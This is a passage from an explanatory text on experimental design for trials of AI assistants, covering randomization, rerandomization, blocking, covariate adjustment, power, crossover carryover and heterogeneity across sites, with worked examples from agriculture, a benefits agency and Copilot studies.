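Repeating ABCDE gave the most precise comparisons, as Gosset would have hoped, but the analysis overstated their variance by more than a third. The mirror-image order was less precise than randomized blocks but appeared more precise. Its errors also depended on which treatments the experimenter compared. The analysis found a false difference between A and E in 16 per cent of the trials, but between C and E in only 2 per cent.

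The figures for the systematic layouts are rough, since they come from 12 and 2 false positives in 120 stretches that share many plots. Piepho and colleagues repeated the exercise on German barley, Indian wheat and Burmese rice in *Supporting Information S1*, the supplement to their paper. False-positive rates were between 4.6 and 5.1 per cent for the randomized layouts, including the 993, and between 4.5 and 6.9 per cent for the mirror-image order. Repeating ABCDE gave too few false positives on the barley and the Indian wheat, and too many, 7.8 per cent, on the rice. The bias was often smaller than on the Rothamsted field, but an experimenter could not have known its direction in advance.

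These results also weaken Gosset's practical argument. The mirror-image order was less precise than randomized blocks on all four fields, and repeating ABCDE was more precise on only two. However, Gosset's own method compared two varieties and might do better.

The 993 layouts are a compromise between the two positions. In each, every treatment has the same average position within its blocks, so a steady trend in the soil affects all five treatments equally. Without this restriction there would be about 1.7 million layouts, counting only those that start with ABCDE. The remaining 993 were enough to give approximately valid error rates, but on the Rothamsted wheat the restriction did not improve precision over ordinary blocks.

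Systematic layouts may still suit other aims. Cao, Grose and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal design for on-farm strip trials*, prefer them when the goal is a smooth map of the best amount of an input across a field. Farmers also like a regular order because it makes them less likely to treat the wrong plot. This advantage matters less in AI trials, since software can follow a random list as easily as an orderly one.

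### A/A tests on past records

Software companies run a version of the uniformity trial called the A/A test. They split users into two groups at random, give both the same software, and check for a statistically significant difference. At the 5 per cent level, about one test in 20 should produce one. If many more do, the assignment, the logging or the calculation of the standard error is probably faulty.

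The benefits agency could run such tests on records from before the assistant arrived:

1. Choose a week from last year.
2. Draw 20 of the 40 offices, by the method planned for the real trial, as an imaginary treatment group.
3. Run the planned analysis and note whether the p-value is below 0.05.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, using many different weeks.

About 50 of the 1,000 imaginary trials should be significant, and any count from 36 to 64 would be unremarkable. Suppose the analyst mistakenly treats the 1,000 caseworkers as if the agency had assigned them individually. The analysis would give a standard error of about 0.63 claims, but the true figure is about 0.94 because the agency assigns whole offices. Roughly 190 of the imaginary trials would then be significant, so the agency would discover the mistake before the real trial began.

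Piepho and colleagues point out that a test like this is strictly valid only for the data it uses, so the agency should choose periods that resemble the planned trial. The test also can't reveal spillovers between neighbors with different treatments, because every plot has the same treatment or, in the agency's case, every office works without the assistant.

### Redrawing a bad layout

The agency might draw its 20 offices and find that nearly all the big-city offices are in the treatment group. According to Speed, Fisher did not adequately address what to do then. But when the statistician L. J. Savage asked Fisher what he would do if a randomly drawn Latin square (a layout with each treatment once in every row and column) had a particular regular pattern, Fisher said he thought he would draw again.

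Morgan and Rubin made this into a formal procedure called rerandomization. The experimenter collects background data and decides in advance how similar the groups must be. The experimenter then draws groups until a draw meets the rule, runs the trial, and analyses it with a randomization test that includes only draws meeting the rule. A common rule uses the Mahalanobis distance, which combines the differences between the groups on all the background data into one number and allows for correlations among them. Experimenters often set the limit so that only one draw in 100 or in 1,000 passes, according to Ribeiro Junior and Branson (2025), in *Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment?*

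The final test needs this restriction for the same reason that the manager's careful arrangement looked worse than it was. If the background data predict the results, the accepted draws have smaller real errors and more variation within the groups, so the usual standard error is too large. The restricted test avoids this problem because it compares the result only with other draws the agency could have used. Rerandomization can therefore provide much of the balance Gosset wanted while keeping the valid test Fisher wanted.

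The rule must also treat the groups symmetrically, so that if a draw passes, the same draw with the groups swapped passes too. With equal group sizes, this keeps the estimated effect unbiased. If an official redraws until the list looks right, there is no defined set of acceptable draws to compare the result with.

Under simplifying assumptions, including equal groups and the same effect on every unit, Morgan and Rubin show that the variance of the estimate falls by the fraction

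(1 − v) × R².

Here R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the background data explain, and v is the share of the variance in chance imbalance between the groups that remains after redrawing. Suppose the agency uses ten background measures that together explain half the variation between offices, and accepts one draw in 100. Then v is about 0.21, and the variance of the estimated effect falls by about 40 per cent. The standard error for the 40 offices would drop from 0.94 to about 0.73 claims.

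Morgan and Rubin advise checking that enough acceptable draws remain, and give fewer than 1,000 as an example of too few. With 40 offices there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20, so even a rule that accepts one in 1,000 leaves about 138 million. With eight offices there are only 70 ways to choose four, so a rule that accepts one in ten leaves about seven, which is far too few to produce a p-value near 0.05.

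The agency could instead correct for imbalances when it analyses the results. Ribeiro Junior and Branson explain that in very large trials, adjusting for all the background data that rerandomization would have used makes the estimate just as precise. In their simulations, rerandomization still improved precision in smaller samples. It also made the results of different methods of analysis agree more closely, which leaves researchers less room to pick the method that gives the most flattering result.

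### Alternate cases and alternate weeks

Giving the assistant to every other case, or switching it on every other week, is a systematic design. Suppose the agency turns the assistant on in odd-numbered weeks, and a fortnightly payment cycle brings easier claims in those weeks, so that each caseworker decides three more. An assistant with no effect would then appear to add three claims per caseworker per week, and a longer trial would not average out the error. There are 924 ways to choose six weeks out of twelve, but strict alternation allows only two, starting with the assistant or without it. Even if the agency chose between those two by tossing a coin, a randomization test could never give a p-value below 0.5.

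Alternating cases also lets staff predict the next assignment. A caseworker who knows that the next claim will go to the assistant can hold back a difficult one. One court trial assigned cases by even and odd case numbers, which is safer if nobody can influence the numbering, but the experimenters have to trust that nobody can.

An agency that likes alternation because it spreads the assistant evenly over the year can get nearly the same spread with random assignment. It can group the twelve weeks into six pairs of neighbouring weeks and toss a coin for each pair to decide which week has the assistant. This gives 64 possible layouts, and a fortnightly cycle no longer favours either condition on average.

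## Blocking, baselines and sample size

Each pair of neighbouring weeks is a block. Blocks protect a trial from a fortnightly cycle and reduce noise, the chance variation that limits how small an effect the trial can detect.

### The smallest detectable effect

Suppose two groups have n₁ and n₂ members, and outcomes within each group have variance σ². The standard error of the difference between the group means is

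√(σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₂).

For the agency, with 500 caseworkers in each group and a variance of 100, this gives the 0.63 claims from the first calculation.

An estimate is significant at the 5 per cent level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of trials would give a significant estimate, because estimates fall below the true effect as often as above it. For 80 per cent of trials to give one, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total, because 80 per cent of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre.

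Bloom (1995) described how to calculate a trial's "minimum detectable effect" as a multiple of the standard error. *The Core Analytics of Randomized Experiments for Social Research* (Bloom, 2006) gives a multiple of 2.8 for a statistical power of 80 per cent, meaning an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect of that size. Very small trials need a larger multiple.

The agency's simplest trial can therefore detect an effect of 2.8 × 0.63, or about 1.8 claims a week. If the assistant added one claim a week, the trial would have only a 35 per cent chance of a significant result, so a non-significant result would be poor evidence that the assistant was useless. Halving the detectable effect requires four times as many people. With equal groups, the agency would need about 785 caseworkers to detect a gain of two claims a week and about 3,140 to detect a gain of one.

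The groups need not be the same size. If the agency could afford only 200 licences and used the other 800 caseworkers as the control group, the standard error would rise to 0.79 and the detectable effect to 2.2 claims, a fairly small loss of precision. With 100 licences, the detectable effect would be about 3 claims. When treatment is expensive, a larger control group can be the best use of a fixed budget. *Power calculations*, a guide from J-PAL, a research centre that specializes in randomized trials, gives a rule under which a trial should have two controls for every treated person if each treated person costs four times as much as each control.

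It is harder to decide what size of effect the trial should be able to detect. From an economic perspective, Bloom suggests the smallest effect whose benefits would exceed the cost of the programme. Many researchers instead use a rule of thumb in which 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but J-PAL warns that those labels come from laboratory experiments on undergraduates. At the agency, a gain of two claims per caseworker is 0.2 standard deviations, which the rule would class as small, but across 1,000 caseworkers it would equal the output of 50 extra staff.

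*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there are no earlier results, and describes this as conservative. It would be optimistic for the agency, where it means a gain of three or four claims a week. A trial just large enough to detect that gain would miss a gain of two claims more than half the time.

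### Blocks and baselines

To block by office, the agency randomly assigns the assistant to half the caseworkers in each of its 40 offices (12 or 13 of the 25). This removes the variance between offices from the comparison, but that is only 5 of the 100 units of variance, so the standard error barely falls, from 0.63 to 0.62.

The agency also knows how many claims each caseworker decided last quarter. Covariate adjustment uses such background data to predict each caseworker's output, subtracts the prediction from the actual result, and compares the two groups on what remains. Suppose that, within an office, last quarter's weekly average has a correlation of 0.7 with output in the trial week, and that both have the same spread. A caseworker who averaged 50 claims in an office that averages 40 would have a predicted output of 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 47. If she has the assistant and decides 49, she is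 two above her prediction, whereas a simple comparison of means would treat her as nine above average.

Adjusting for a baseline measure that has a correlation of r with the outcome leaves a share of 1 − r² of the outcome's variance. With r = 0.7, that share is 0.51, so the required sample falls from 95 units to about 48.

| Design | Variance left | Standard error | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
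| Lots among all 1,000 | 100 | 0.63 | 1.8 claims |
| Lots within each office | 95 | 0.62 | 1.7 claims |
| Lots within each office, adjusting for last quarter | 48 | 0.44 | 1.2 claims |

Using the baseline improves precision about as much as doubling the number of caseworkers, and the agency already has it on file. Blocking by office is still worth doing, since it takes almost no effort and stops one office from getting most of the licences by chance, but it won't make up for too small a sample.

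Blocking usually reduces variance more on farms than in offices. Neighbouring plots share their soil, and on the Rothamsted wheat, blocking cut the variance of a comparison by about a fifth. Colleagues in an office share a manager and a local caseload but differ greatly in speed. Fisher also used covariates on farms. According to Piepho, Fisher proposed adjusting for each plot's position within its block, which corrects for a steady trend in the soil.

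Blocking helps more than adjusting for a baseline when the groups differ a lot and past results are poor predictors of new ones. Suppose the agency measures claimants' satisfaction instead, and 60 of the 100 units of variance lie between offices because some towns have much longer waiting times. Blocking by office would cut the standard error from 0.63 to 0.40. If scores from an old satisfaction survey had a within-office correlation of only 0.2 with the new scores, adjusting for them would remove just 4 per cent of the remaining variance. If the agency had never surveyed claimants before, it would have no baseline to adjust for.

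The agency must collect the baseline before anyone learns who will get the assistant. If it measured "confidence with difficult claims" in the second week of the trial, the assistant might already have raised that confidence, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends measuring performance, expertise and experience with AI before randomization, and blocking on expertise and experience with AI in trials with fewer than 500 people.

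Measuring the outcome more than once also reduces noise, and teaching slides from EGAP, a research network, list it alongside blocking and baselines. If the variation that last quarter's output can't predict were independent from week to week, averaging four weeks would halve the standard error again, to 0.22. The real gain would be smaller because some of that variation lasts for weeks, for example when a caseworker has a sick child for a month.

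### Matched pairs and Latin squares

The smallest block is a pair. The agency could rank the caseworkers in each office by last quarter's output, pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair gets the assistant. If the members of each pair had exactly the same past output, pairing would give the same standard error as covariate adjustment, 0.44. Pairing also works when the relation between past and present output is not a straight line. But if one member of a pair resigns, the other has no partner to be compared with.

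Pairing can hurt very small trials because it reduces the number of possible random assignments. The eight offices in the earlier randomization test could be assigned in 70 ways, but grouping them into four pairs leaves only 16, which raises the smallest possible two-sided p-value from 0.03 to 0.125. With 20 pairs there are more than a million possible assignments, so this is no longer a problem.

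A Latin square blocks in two directions. Fisher was working on such squares by 1924, for fields where the soil might vary along both the rows and the columns of plots. In an office, the rows can be people and the columns weeks. For example, a three-by-three square could compare no AI, a tool that only drafts letters, and the full assistant.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker A | No AI | Letters | Full |
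| Caseworker B | Letters | Full | No AI |
| Caseworker C | Full | No AI | Letters |

Each caseworker works under each condition once, and each condition occurs once every week. A fast caseworker therefore adds the same amount to each condition's total, and so does a week of easy claims. Nine results are far too few, so the agency would form hundreds of these trios of caseworkers and randomly choose a square for each.

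Differences between weeks cancel exactly only if they change both groups' results by the same amount. If easy claims helped people working without AI more than people who had it, the comparison would depend on which weeks the trial included.

### Crossover trials and carryover

With two conditions, the same idea produces a crossover trial. Half the caseworkers start with the assistant and then work without it, and the other half do the reverse. Each caseworker serves as their own control, and because both conditions are in use every week, changes in the caseload affect both equally.

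A crossover trial can be much more precise. Suppose all 1,000 caseworkers take part, the agency counts one week of output in each condition, and each person's two results have a within-office correlation of 0.7. The difference between the two results then has a variance of 2 × 95 × (1 − 0.7) = 57, and the standard error of the estimated effect is √(57/1,000), or 0.24 claims, compared with 0.44 for the best design so far. A crossover trial with 143 caseworkers would be as precise as the simplest trial with 1,000.

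The design relies on people returning to their old way of working when they lose the assistant. If something from the first period affects the second, statisticians call it carryover. Suppose the assistant adds two claims while people have it, and those who had it first also learn techniques from it that are worth one claim afterwards:

| Order | First period | Second period | With AI minus without |
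|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 42 | 41 | 1 |
| AI second | 40 | 42 | 2 |

The average of the last column is 1.5, although the true effect is 2. In general, the estimate is too low by half the carryover. If people instead grew dependent on the assistant and decided one fewer claim after losing it, the estimate would be too high, at 2.5. Adding more caseworkers wouldn't correct either error.

Farm experimenters have the same problem with fertilizer. Some of the phosphate spread on a plot this year stays in the soil and feeds next year's crop, so a plot that moves from treatment to control is still partly fertilized. They can grow an unfertilized crop in between to use up the residue, or measure the residual effect separately. A trial of AI can include a similar gap, but a few weeks without the assistant won't make people forget what they learned from using it.

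*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites some evidence of this learning from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer-support agents. During outages of the AI assistant, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. A crossover trial in that call centre would have counted part of the assistant's benefit as normal performance without AI.

The agency could test for carryover by adding each person's two results. In the table, people who had AI first total 83 claims and the others 82, and the difference of one is the carryover. But adding the results keeps the lasting differences between people, which subtracting would remove, so the standard error is about 1.1 claims and the test would reliably detect only a carryover of more than three. A non-significant result is therefore no reason to trust the crossover estimate. It is safer to analyse the first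 period alone, which carryover can't affect, and accept the larger standard error.

In the Latin square above, nobody uses the letters tool straight after the full assistant, so what people learn from the assistant one week never affects their results with the letters tool the next. Adding a second square with the weeks in reverse order makes each condition follow each of the others equally often. This balances carryover from the week before but doesn't remove it.

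Crossover trials suit short tasks and tools from which users learn little. The evaluation organization METR went further in its 2025 trial of experienced developers, randomizing individual tasks so that each developer was a block. Separate groups are usually better for testing an assistant that may change people's skills over months.

### Three trials of a coding assistant

Even thousands of participants may not be enough when the outcome is noisy. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three company trials of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The main outcome was the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code that colleagues review), each treated as a completed task.

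| Company | Developers | Estimated increase | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | 27.4% | 12.9 | 64% |
| Accenture | 320 | 17.9% | 18.7 | 30% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,054 | 54.0% | 42.6 | 6% |
| All three, after exclusions | 4,867 | 26.1% | 10.3 | 100% |

The increases are for developers who took up Copilot because their company offered it. To combine them, Cui and colleagues weighted each estimate by one over its squared standard error. The largest trial got the least weight because the manufacturer gave everyone access within about six weeks, leaving little time to compare developers with and without Copilot.

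Given its standard error, the manufacturer's trial alone could detect only a change of about 120 per cent or more. The pooled estimate is 26.08 per cent, with a standard error of 10.3 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 6 to 46 per cent. The smallest effect that the pooled trials could detect with 80 per cent power was 29 per cent, which is larger than the pooled estimate.

Much of the noise came from the outcome measure, weekly pull requests. Before the trial, developers in Microsoft's control group averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49. Developers had none in more than 60 per cent of weeks, while one developer had 892 in a single week. The standard deviation was 1.7 times the mean, compared with a quarter of the mean at the benefits agency. Microsoft would therefore need almost 50 times as many people as the agency to detect the same percentage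 change from a single week of output.

Low take-up made this worse. In the first two weeks, only 8.5 per cent of Microsoft's treatment group signed up, against 0.5 per cent of the control group. J-PAL's formula divides the smallest detectable effect by the difference in take-up. With a difference of only 8 percentage points, that effect was about twelve times as large as it would have been if all of the treatment group and none of the control group had used the tool. Reminder emails raised sign-ups to 42.5 per cent, but Microsoft soon gave the control group access.

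Cui and colleagues used each developer's other weeks as a baseline and adjusted for conditions that affected everyone in a given week. They also calculated a difference-in-differences estimate, which doesn't rely on the lottery, and found an increase of only 6.2 per cent, with a standard error of 1.7. That standard error is much smaller than the experimental one, but it doesn't include selection bias. The observational estimate was lower than the experimental one at Microsoft (8 per cent against 27) and higher at Accenture (53 per cent against 18).

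A noisy trial can also exaggerate a real effect. With a standard error of 10.3, an estimate has to exceed about 20 per cent to be significant. If Copilot's true effect had been 10 per cent, any significant positive result would have been at least twice the true effect. Accenture abandoned another trial after layoffs affected 42 per cent of participants. That trial produced an estimate of −39 per cent with a standard error of 37, and including it lowers the pooled estimate to 21 per cent.

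These numbers are out of date because the trials took place in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot mainly completed the code a developer was typing. Current tools carry out whole programming tasks. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied two newer tools, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, at Microsoft, and estimated that engineers who adopted one merged about 24 per cent more pull requests than they would have otherwise.

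The similarity to 26 per cent is a coincidence, not a replication. Engineers in the 2026 study already had the older kind of Copilot, so the study estimates what the new tools added to it, and it did not randomize access. Murphy-Hill and colleagues describe the results of randomized field experiments on developers as mixed, ranging from no significant change in merged pull requests to a significant increase.

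### A stricter threshold for new claims

The pooled Copilot result has a p-value of about 0.011, which meets the usual threshold of 0.05 but not the threshold of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines* sets for novel claims about the effects of AI. The document allows less strict thresholds for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people in each group. The Copilot trials were large enough, but the researchers registered them only afterwards.

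The stricter threshold requires a larger sample. An estimate now has to lie 2.81 standard errors from zero, so for 80 per cent power the true effect must be 2.81 + 0.84 = 3.65 standard errors. The sample grows with the square of this multiple:

(3.65 / 2.80)² ≈ 1.7,

an increase of about 70 per cent. To detect two claims a week, the agency would need about 1,330 caseworkers instead of 785, more than it employs. With blocks and last quarter's output it would need about 645 instead of 380, so a good baseline more than pays for the stricter threshold.

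*Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017) proposes lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, mainly to reduce false positives. Suppose researchers test 1,100 possible effects, of which 100 are real, roughly the odds the paper suggests for psychology experiments. With 80 per cent power, they detect 80 of the real effects. At the 0.05 threshold they also get 50 false positives, so 38 per cent of their discoveries are false. At 0.005, with the same power, they get 5 false positives, or 6 per cent of their discoveries.

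In replication projects, original results with p below 0.005 also held up more often than those with p between 0.005 and 0.05. The rates were 50 and 24 per cent in psychology, and 85 and 44 per cent in experimental economics, though the economics figures come from only 16 studies. *Principles and Guidelines* adds that early trials in a new field set precedents, and that their analysts make many choices, any of which could produce a significant result by luck.

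However, the benefit depends heavily on the odds that a tested effect is real. If half of tested effects are real, the 0.05 threshold already gives a false discovery rate of 6 per cent. Assuming that only one in eleven is real seems too pessimistic for testing whether a widely used assistant changes its users' output at all, but more suitable for a search through dozens of outcomes and subgroups. Benjamin and colleagues accept that the right threshold varies with these odds and with how serious each kind of error is, but they want a common default.

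A stricter threshold also makes researchers miss more real effects unless they enlarge their trials. If the sample size stays the same, power falls from 80 to 50 per cent, which is a serious problem when the missed effect is a harm. Recruiting the 70 per cent more people needed to restore power can take months, during which the developer may replace the model. Critics also object that the false-positive calculation leaves out selective reporting, since an analyst who tries enough variations can get a p-value below 0.005 as well. Benjamin and colleagues agree that the threshold does not replace registering the analysis in advance.

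They also say that their standard applies to claims of discovery, not policy decisions. If the agency's trial estimated a gain of one claim with a p-value of 0.02, the agency should describe the evidence as suggestive, but it could still reasonably keep a cheap assistant while collecting more data.

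## Effects that differ between sites and between people

The assistant probably doesn't add the same number of claims in every office and for every caseworker, although the agency assumed so in its sample-size calculations. Offices with long, disputed cases may gain less than offices with routine ones, and a new recruit may gain more than someone with fifteen years in the job. Real variation of this kind, called heterogeneity, makes the assistant's effect elsewhere harder to predict and can make an average misleading.

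### Many sites, few people at each

Plant breeders run multi-environment trials because a variety that does well in one district can do badly in the next. Piepho discusses an example from Fisher's *The Design of Experiments*, in which researchers repeat an experiment on ten farms for five years. Nobody can reproduce the conditions of those ten farms at will, so farmers elsewhere need to know how much their own results are likely to differ from the trial's. In similar country, they will probably differ about as much as the ten farms' results differed from each other. Statisticians call this variation in a treatment's effect between farms an interaction, and Fisher concluded that "the interaction with farms supplies the appropriate estimate of error".

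The variation between plots on a single farm is therefore the wrong yardstick for predicting results on other farms. Piepho gives the formula for a trial with m sites, n seasons and r plots of each treatment at every site in every season. Half the variance of the estimated difference between two treatments is

A/m + B/n + C/(mn) + σ²/(mnr).

A is the treatment-by-site variance, which measures how much the treatments' relative performance changes from site to site. B is the corresponding variance for seasons. C covers changes specific to one site in one season, such as a late frost on one farm, and σ² is the residual variance between plots with the same treatment. Adding plots at the same sites increases r, which reduces only the last term, while adding sites reduces every term except B/n.

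Suppose the agency draws lots within each office, and the assistant's true effect varies between offices with a standard deviation of 3 claims. For a trial lasting one season, with half of N caseworkers treated, the variance of the estimated average effect is

3²/m + 4 × 95/N.

The 3 is the standard deviation of the effect across offices. It doesn't need doubling, because the effect is already a difference between two conditions. The 95 is the variance between caseworkers in the same office. For 1,000 caseworkers in 40 offices, the variance of the estimated average effect is 3²/40 + 4 × 95/1,000 = 0.225 + 0.38, so the standard error is 0.78 claims. If the same 1,000 people worked in four very large offices, the standard error would be 1.62 claims.

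| Caseworkers | Offices | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.62 |
| 160 | 40 | 1.61 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 1.50 |

A trial with four caseworkers in each of 40 offices would be as precise as one with 250 caseworkers in each of four offices. Adding more caseworkers could not bring the four-office trial's standard error below 1.5.

The four-office trial is even less precise than its standard error suggests, because the agency would have to estimate the variation between offices from only four results. The 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 3.2 standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of about 2, or roughly five claims. With 40 offices, it would extend about 1.6 claims on each side.

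Variation between years affects the calculation in the same way. If the assistant's effect also varied from year to year with a standard deviation of 1, a trial in a single year could never predict other years with a standard error below 1, however many offices took part. The agency also couldn't estimate this variation from one year's data. Piepho notes that reliable recommendations about crop varieties take several years of testing.

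### Which offices is the estimate for?

The formula applies when someone wants to predict effects at sites that were not in the trial. If the agency runs the trial in all 40 of its offices and only wants the average effect there, it can treat the offices as fixed. Differences between offices then add no error, so the standard error goes back to 0.62. If a ministry wants to use the result for several hundred similar offices, it should treat the 40 as random, meaning a sample from a larger population, and use 0.78.

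With only four offices, the fixed analysis would still give a standard error of 0.62, although the standard error for predicting effects elsewhere is 1.62. The choice between these figures depends on who will use the answer, so it can't be left to statistical software. Piepho criticizes a popular way of analysing variety trials because it effectively treats the environments as fixed. Its conclusions then apply only to the places in the trials, but breeders want to choose varieties for a whole region.

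Plant breeders call that larger population the target population of environments, a term that Comstock and Moll introduced in 1963. For the ministry, it might be every benefits office in the country over the next two years. If the ministry defines this population before the trial, it can check whether the chosen sites could represent it. Five offices whose managers volunteered do not, and treating those offices as random in the analysis won't correct for the managers' enthusiasm. The ministry would have to draw the offices by lot from a full list, or at least include reluctant ones.

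Breeders often divide a target population into zones within which effects vary little. The ministry could do the same with city and rural offices. According to Piepho, two zones with closely related results need fewer trials each than a zone that resembles no other, because analysts can use each zone's results to improve the estimates for the other. A joint analysis of maize trials in Germany and Poland made the estimates much more precise without any change to the trials' design.

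Borrowing information from other offices also improves the estimate for a single office. In an office of 25 caseworkers, the estimated effect has a standard error of 3.9 claims, so the estimates for the 40 offices would vary a great deal even if the assistant worked equally well in all of them. Suppose one office shows a gain of 8 claims when the average is 2. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 3 claims across offices, the best prediction keeps only 9/(9 + 15.2), or 37 per cent, of the office's distance from the average, which gives a gain of about 4.2 claims. If an agency ranked its offices by the raw estimates, the differences in rank would be mostly due to chance.

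### Variation between AI studies

The agency's standard deviation of 3 claims is invented, and it is larger than the average effect of 2. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, suggest that a spread this large relative to the average is plausible. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates of how AI coding assistants affect productivity, from 14 studies, 10 of them randomized. The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations of the outcome (95 per cent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58), and the true effects varied between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.47.

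The confidence interval describes the average effect over all settings. The range for a single new setting is far wider, from roughly −0.6 to 1.3. If true effects follow a bell curve, AI assistance would reduce productivity in about one setting in four, so METR's 2025 trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down, would not be unusual.

The study setting explained about 36 per cent of the variation in effects between studies. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. A company that extrapolated from laboratory results would therefore probably expect too much. But only three of the studies took place in companies, and their average is too imprecise to distinguish a useful gain from none.

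These figures probably exaggerate the variation a single employer would see, because the studies used different tools and measures, such as time per task and lines of code, and differed in quality. The average effect was 0.08 in studies with a lower risk of bias and 0.50 in the others, although that difference was not statistically significant. The studies appeared between 2022 and 2025, so they provide little evidence about the coding agents of 2026.

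Other reviews have found similarly large variation. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics learning, puts the average effect at 0.52 and the standard deviation between studies at 0.42. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, estimated an average gain of 17 per cent across many tasks and sectors, but the effects varied substantially.

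Estimates can also differ a lot when the true effects are the same. In the three GitHub Copilot trials that Cui and colleagues analysed, the estimates ranged from 18 to 54 per cent, but their standard errors were so large that they would usually have differed by more than this even if Copilot had the same effect in every trial. The trials therefore can't show whether Copilot helped one company more than another.

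### Sixty-six firms and seven workflows

A six-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot for office work, which helps with email, meetings and documents, had enough sites to resemble a multi-environment trial. Researchers randomly chose which of 7,137 workers at 66 firms got the tool. In the second half of the trial, the 80 per cent of treated workers who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email. The researchers did not detect any change in the amount or mix of work.

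An analysis of email time over the whole trial estimated that access saved 1.29 hours a week, from a starting average of 11.65. The standard error of 0.19 hours was clustered by firm, so it includes differences in the effect between firms and sets a rough upper limit on them. If those differences accounted for all the error, their standard deviation across the 66 firms would be 0.19 × √66, or about 1.5 hours, and about a fifth of firms would see no saving. The true standard deviation must be lower, because some of the error comes from ordinary variation between workers.

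Sixty-six sites is a good number, but the firms had all bought licences and agreed to assign some at random when such tools were new. Like a farm trial run for a single season, the trial covered only one period, so its results best predict effects at similar firms at that time.

The opposite design has enormous numbers of people and very few sites. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, reported randomized experiments in seven workflows at one international online retailer between September 2023 and June 2024. They had detailed sales data for five:

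| Workflow | What the control group got | Sample | Change in sales | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A message that no help was available | 44,614 | +16.3% | 5.8 |
| Search queries | Basic translation | 1,849,382 | +2.9% | 1.4 |
| Product descriptions | Existing human text, if any | 4,772,937 | +2.1% | 0.8 |
| Marketing messages | Standard human-written messages | 13,715,528 | +1.6% | 3.2 |
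| Titles of Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | 1,244,016 | −4.5% | 4.0 |

The sample consists of products for the advertising workflow and consumers for the rest. The retailer supplied only its own summaries for the other two workflows. According to these summaries, an AI agent that contested disputed payments raised the success rate by 15 per cent, and live translation in customer-service chats raised satisfaction by 5.2 per cent.

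Much of the chatbot's large effect comes from comparing it with a control group that got no help at all. In a further experiment, consumers served by the chatbot with human backup spent 11.5 per cent more than those served only by human agents, but the difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level. Because one technical team built all the applications, Fang and colleagues attribute most of the variation in effects to what AI added to existing practice. The four estimates other than the chatbot's differ by no more than chance would explain.

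Suppose the retailer wanted to predict the effect of AI in an eighth workflow. If the five were a random sample of its workflows, the average effect would be 3.7 per cent with a standard error of 3.4, and the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −6 to 13 per cent. The sample size for this question is five workflows, even though more than 20 million consumers took part.

The five were not a random sample either. Managers chose the workflows they thought most promising, so the average is more likely to be too high than too low for the rest. By 2025 the retailer used AI in more than 60 applications. If it had chosen seven of those at random, the same experiments would have been a much better guide to the others.

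### Conditional effects

Fang and colleagues also found that newer and less active consumers responded more strongly to AI. Findings like this concern conditional effects, which are average effects among people who share some characteristic. If X stands for years of experience, the conditional effect for people with two years is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = 2].

If an agency randomly chooses which caseworkers get an AI assistant, the experienced caseworkers with the assistant are comparable to the experienced ones without it. The difference between their average outcomes estimates the average effect on experienced staff, though nobody can observe the effect on a single caseworker.

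To measure how effects differ between groups, the agency has to define the groups by something it knew before the trial. Comparing heavy users of the assistant with everyone in the control group would reintroduce selection bias, because the agency can't identify who in the control group would have been a heavy user.

A subgroup analysis usually tests whether the effect differs between two groups. This difference, called an interaction, is much harder to estimate than the average effect. In a trial of N people with outcome variance σ², half of them treated, the estimated average effect has a variance of 4σ²/N. If half the sample are novices and half are experienced staff, the estimate for each group has a variance of 8σ²/N. The variances add when one estimate is subtracted from the other, so the estimated interaction has a variance of 16σ²/N and a standard error twice that of the average effect.

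Suppose the assistant adds 2.5 claims for novices and 1.5 for experienced staff. The average effect is 2 and the interaction is 1. The interaction is half as large as the average effect and its standard error is twice as large, so the trial must be four times as precise to detect it, which takes 4², or 16, times as many people. The agency needed about 785 caseworkers to detect the average effect, so it would need about 12,500 to detect the interaction.

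Most trials are sized to detect an average effect, so they can detect only very large differences between groups. Analysts sometimes make the mistake of concluding that two groups differ because the effect is significant in one and not in the other. In the trial at 66 firms, Copilot cut the time to finish a shared document by 54 hours among workers with relatively many colleagues who had licences, and by 18 hours among the rest. Only the first result was significant. However, the difference of 36 hours has a standard error of about 30 hours, if the two estimates are independent, so the trial gives little reason to think the effects differ.

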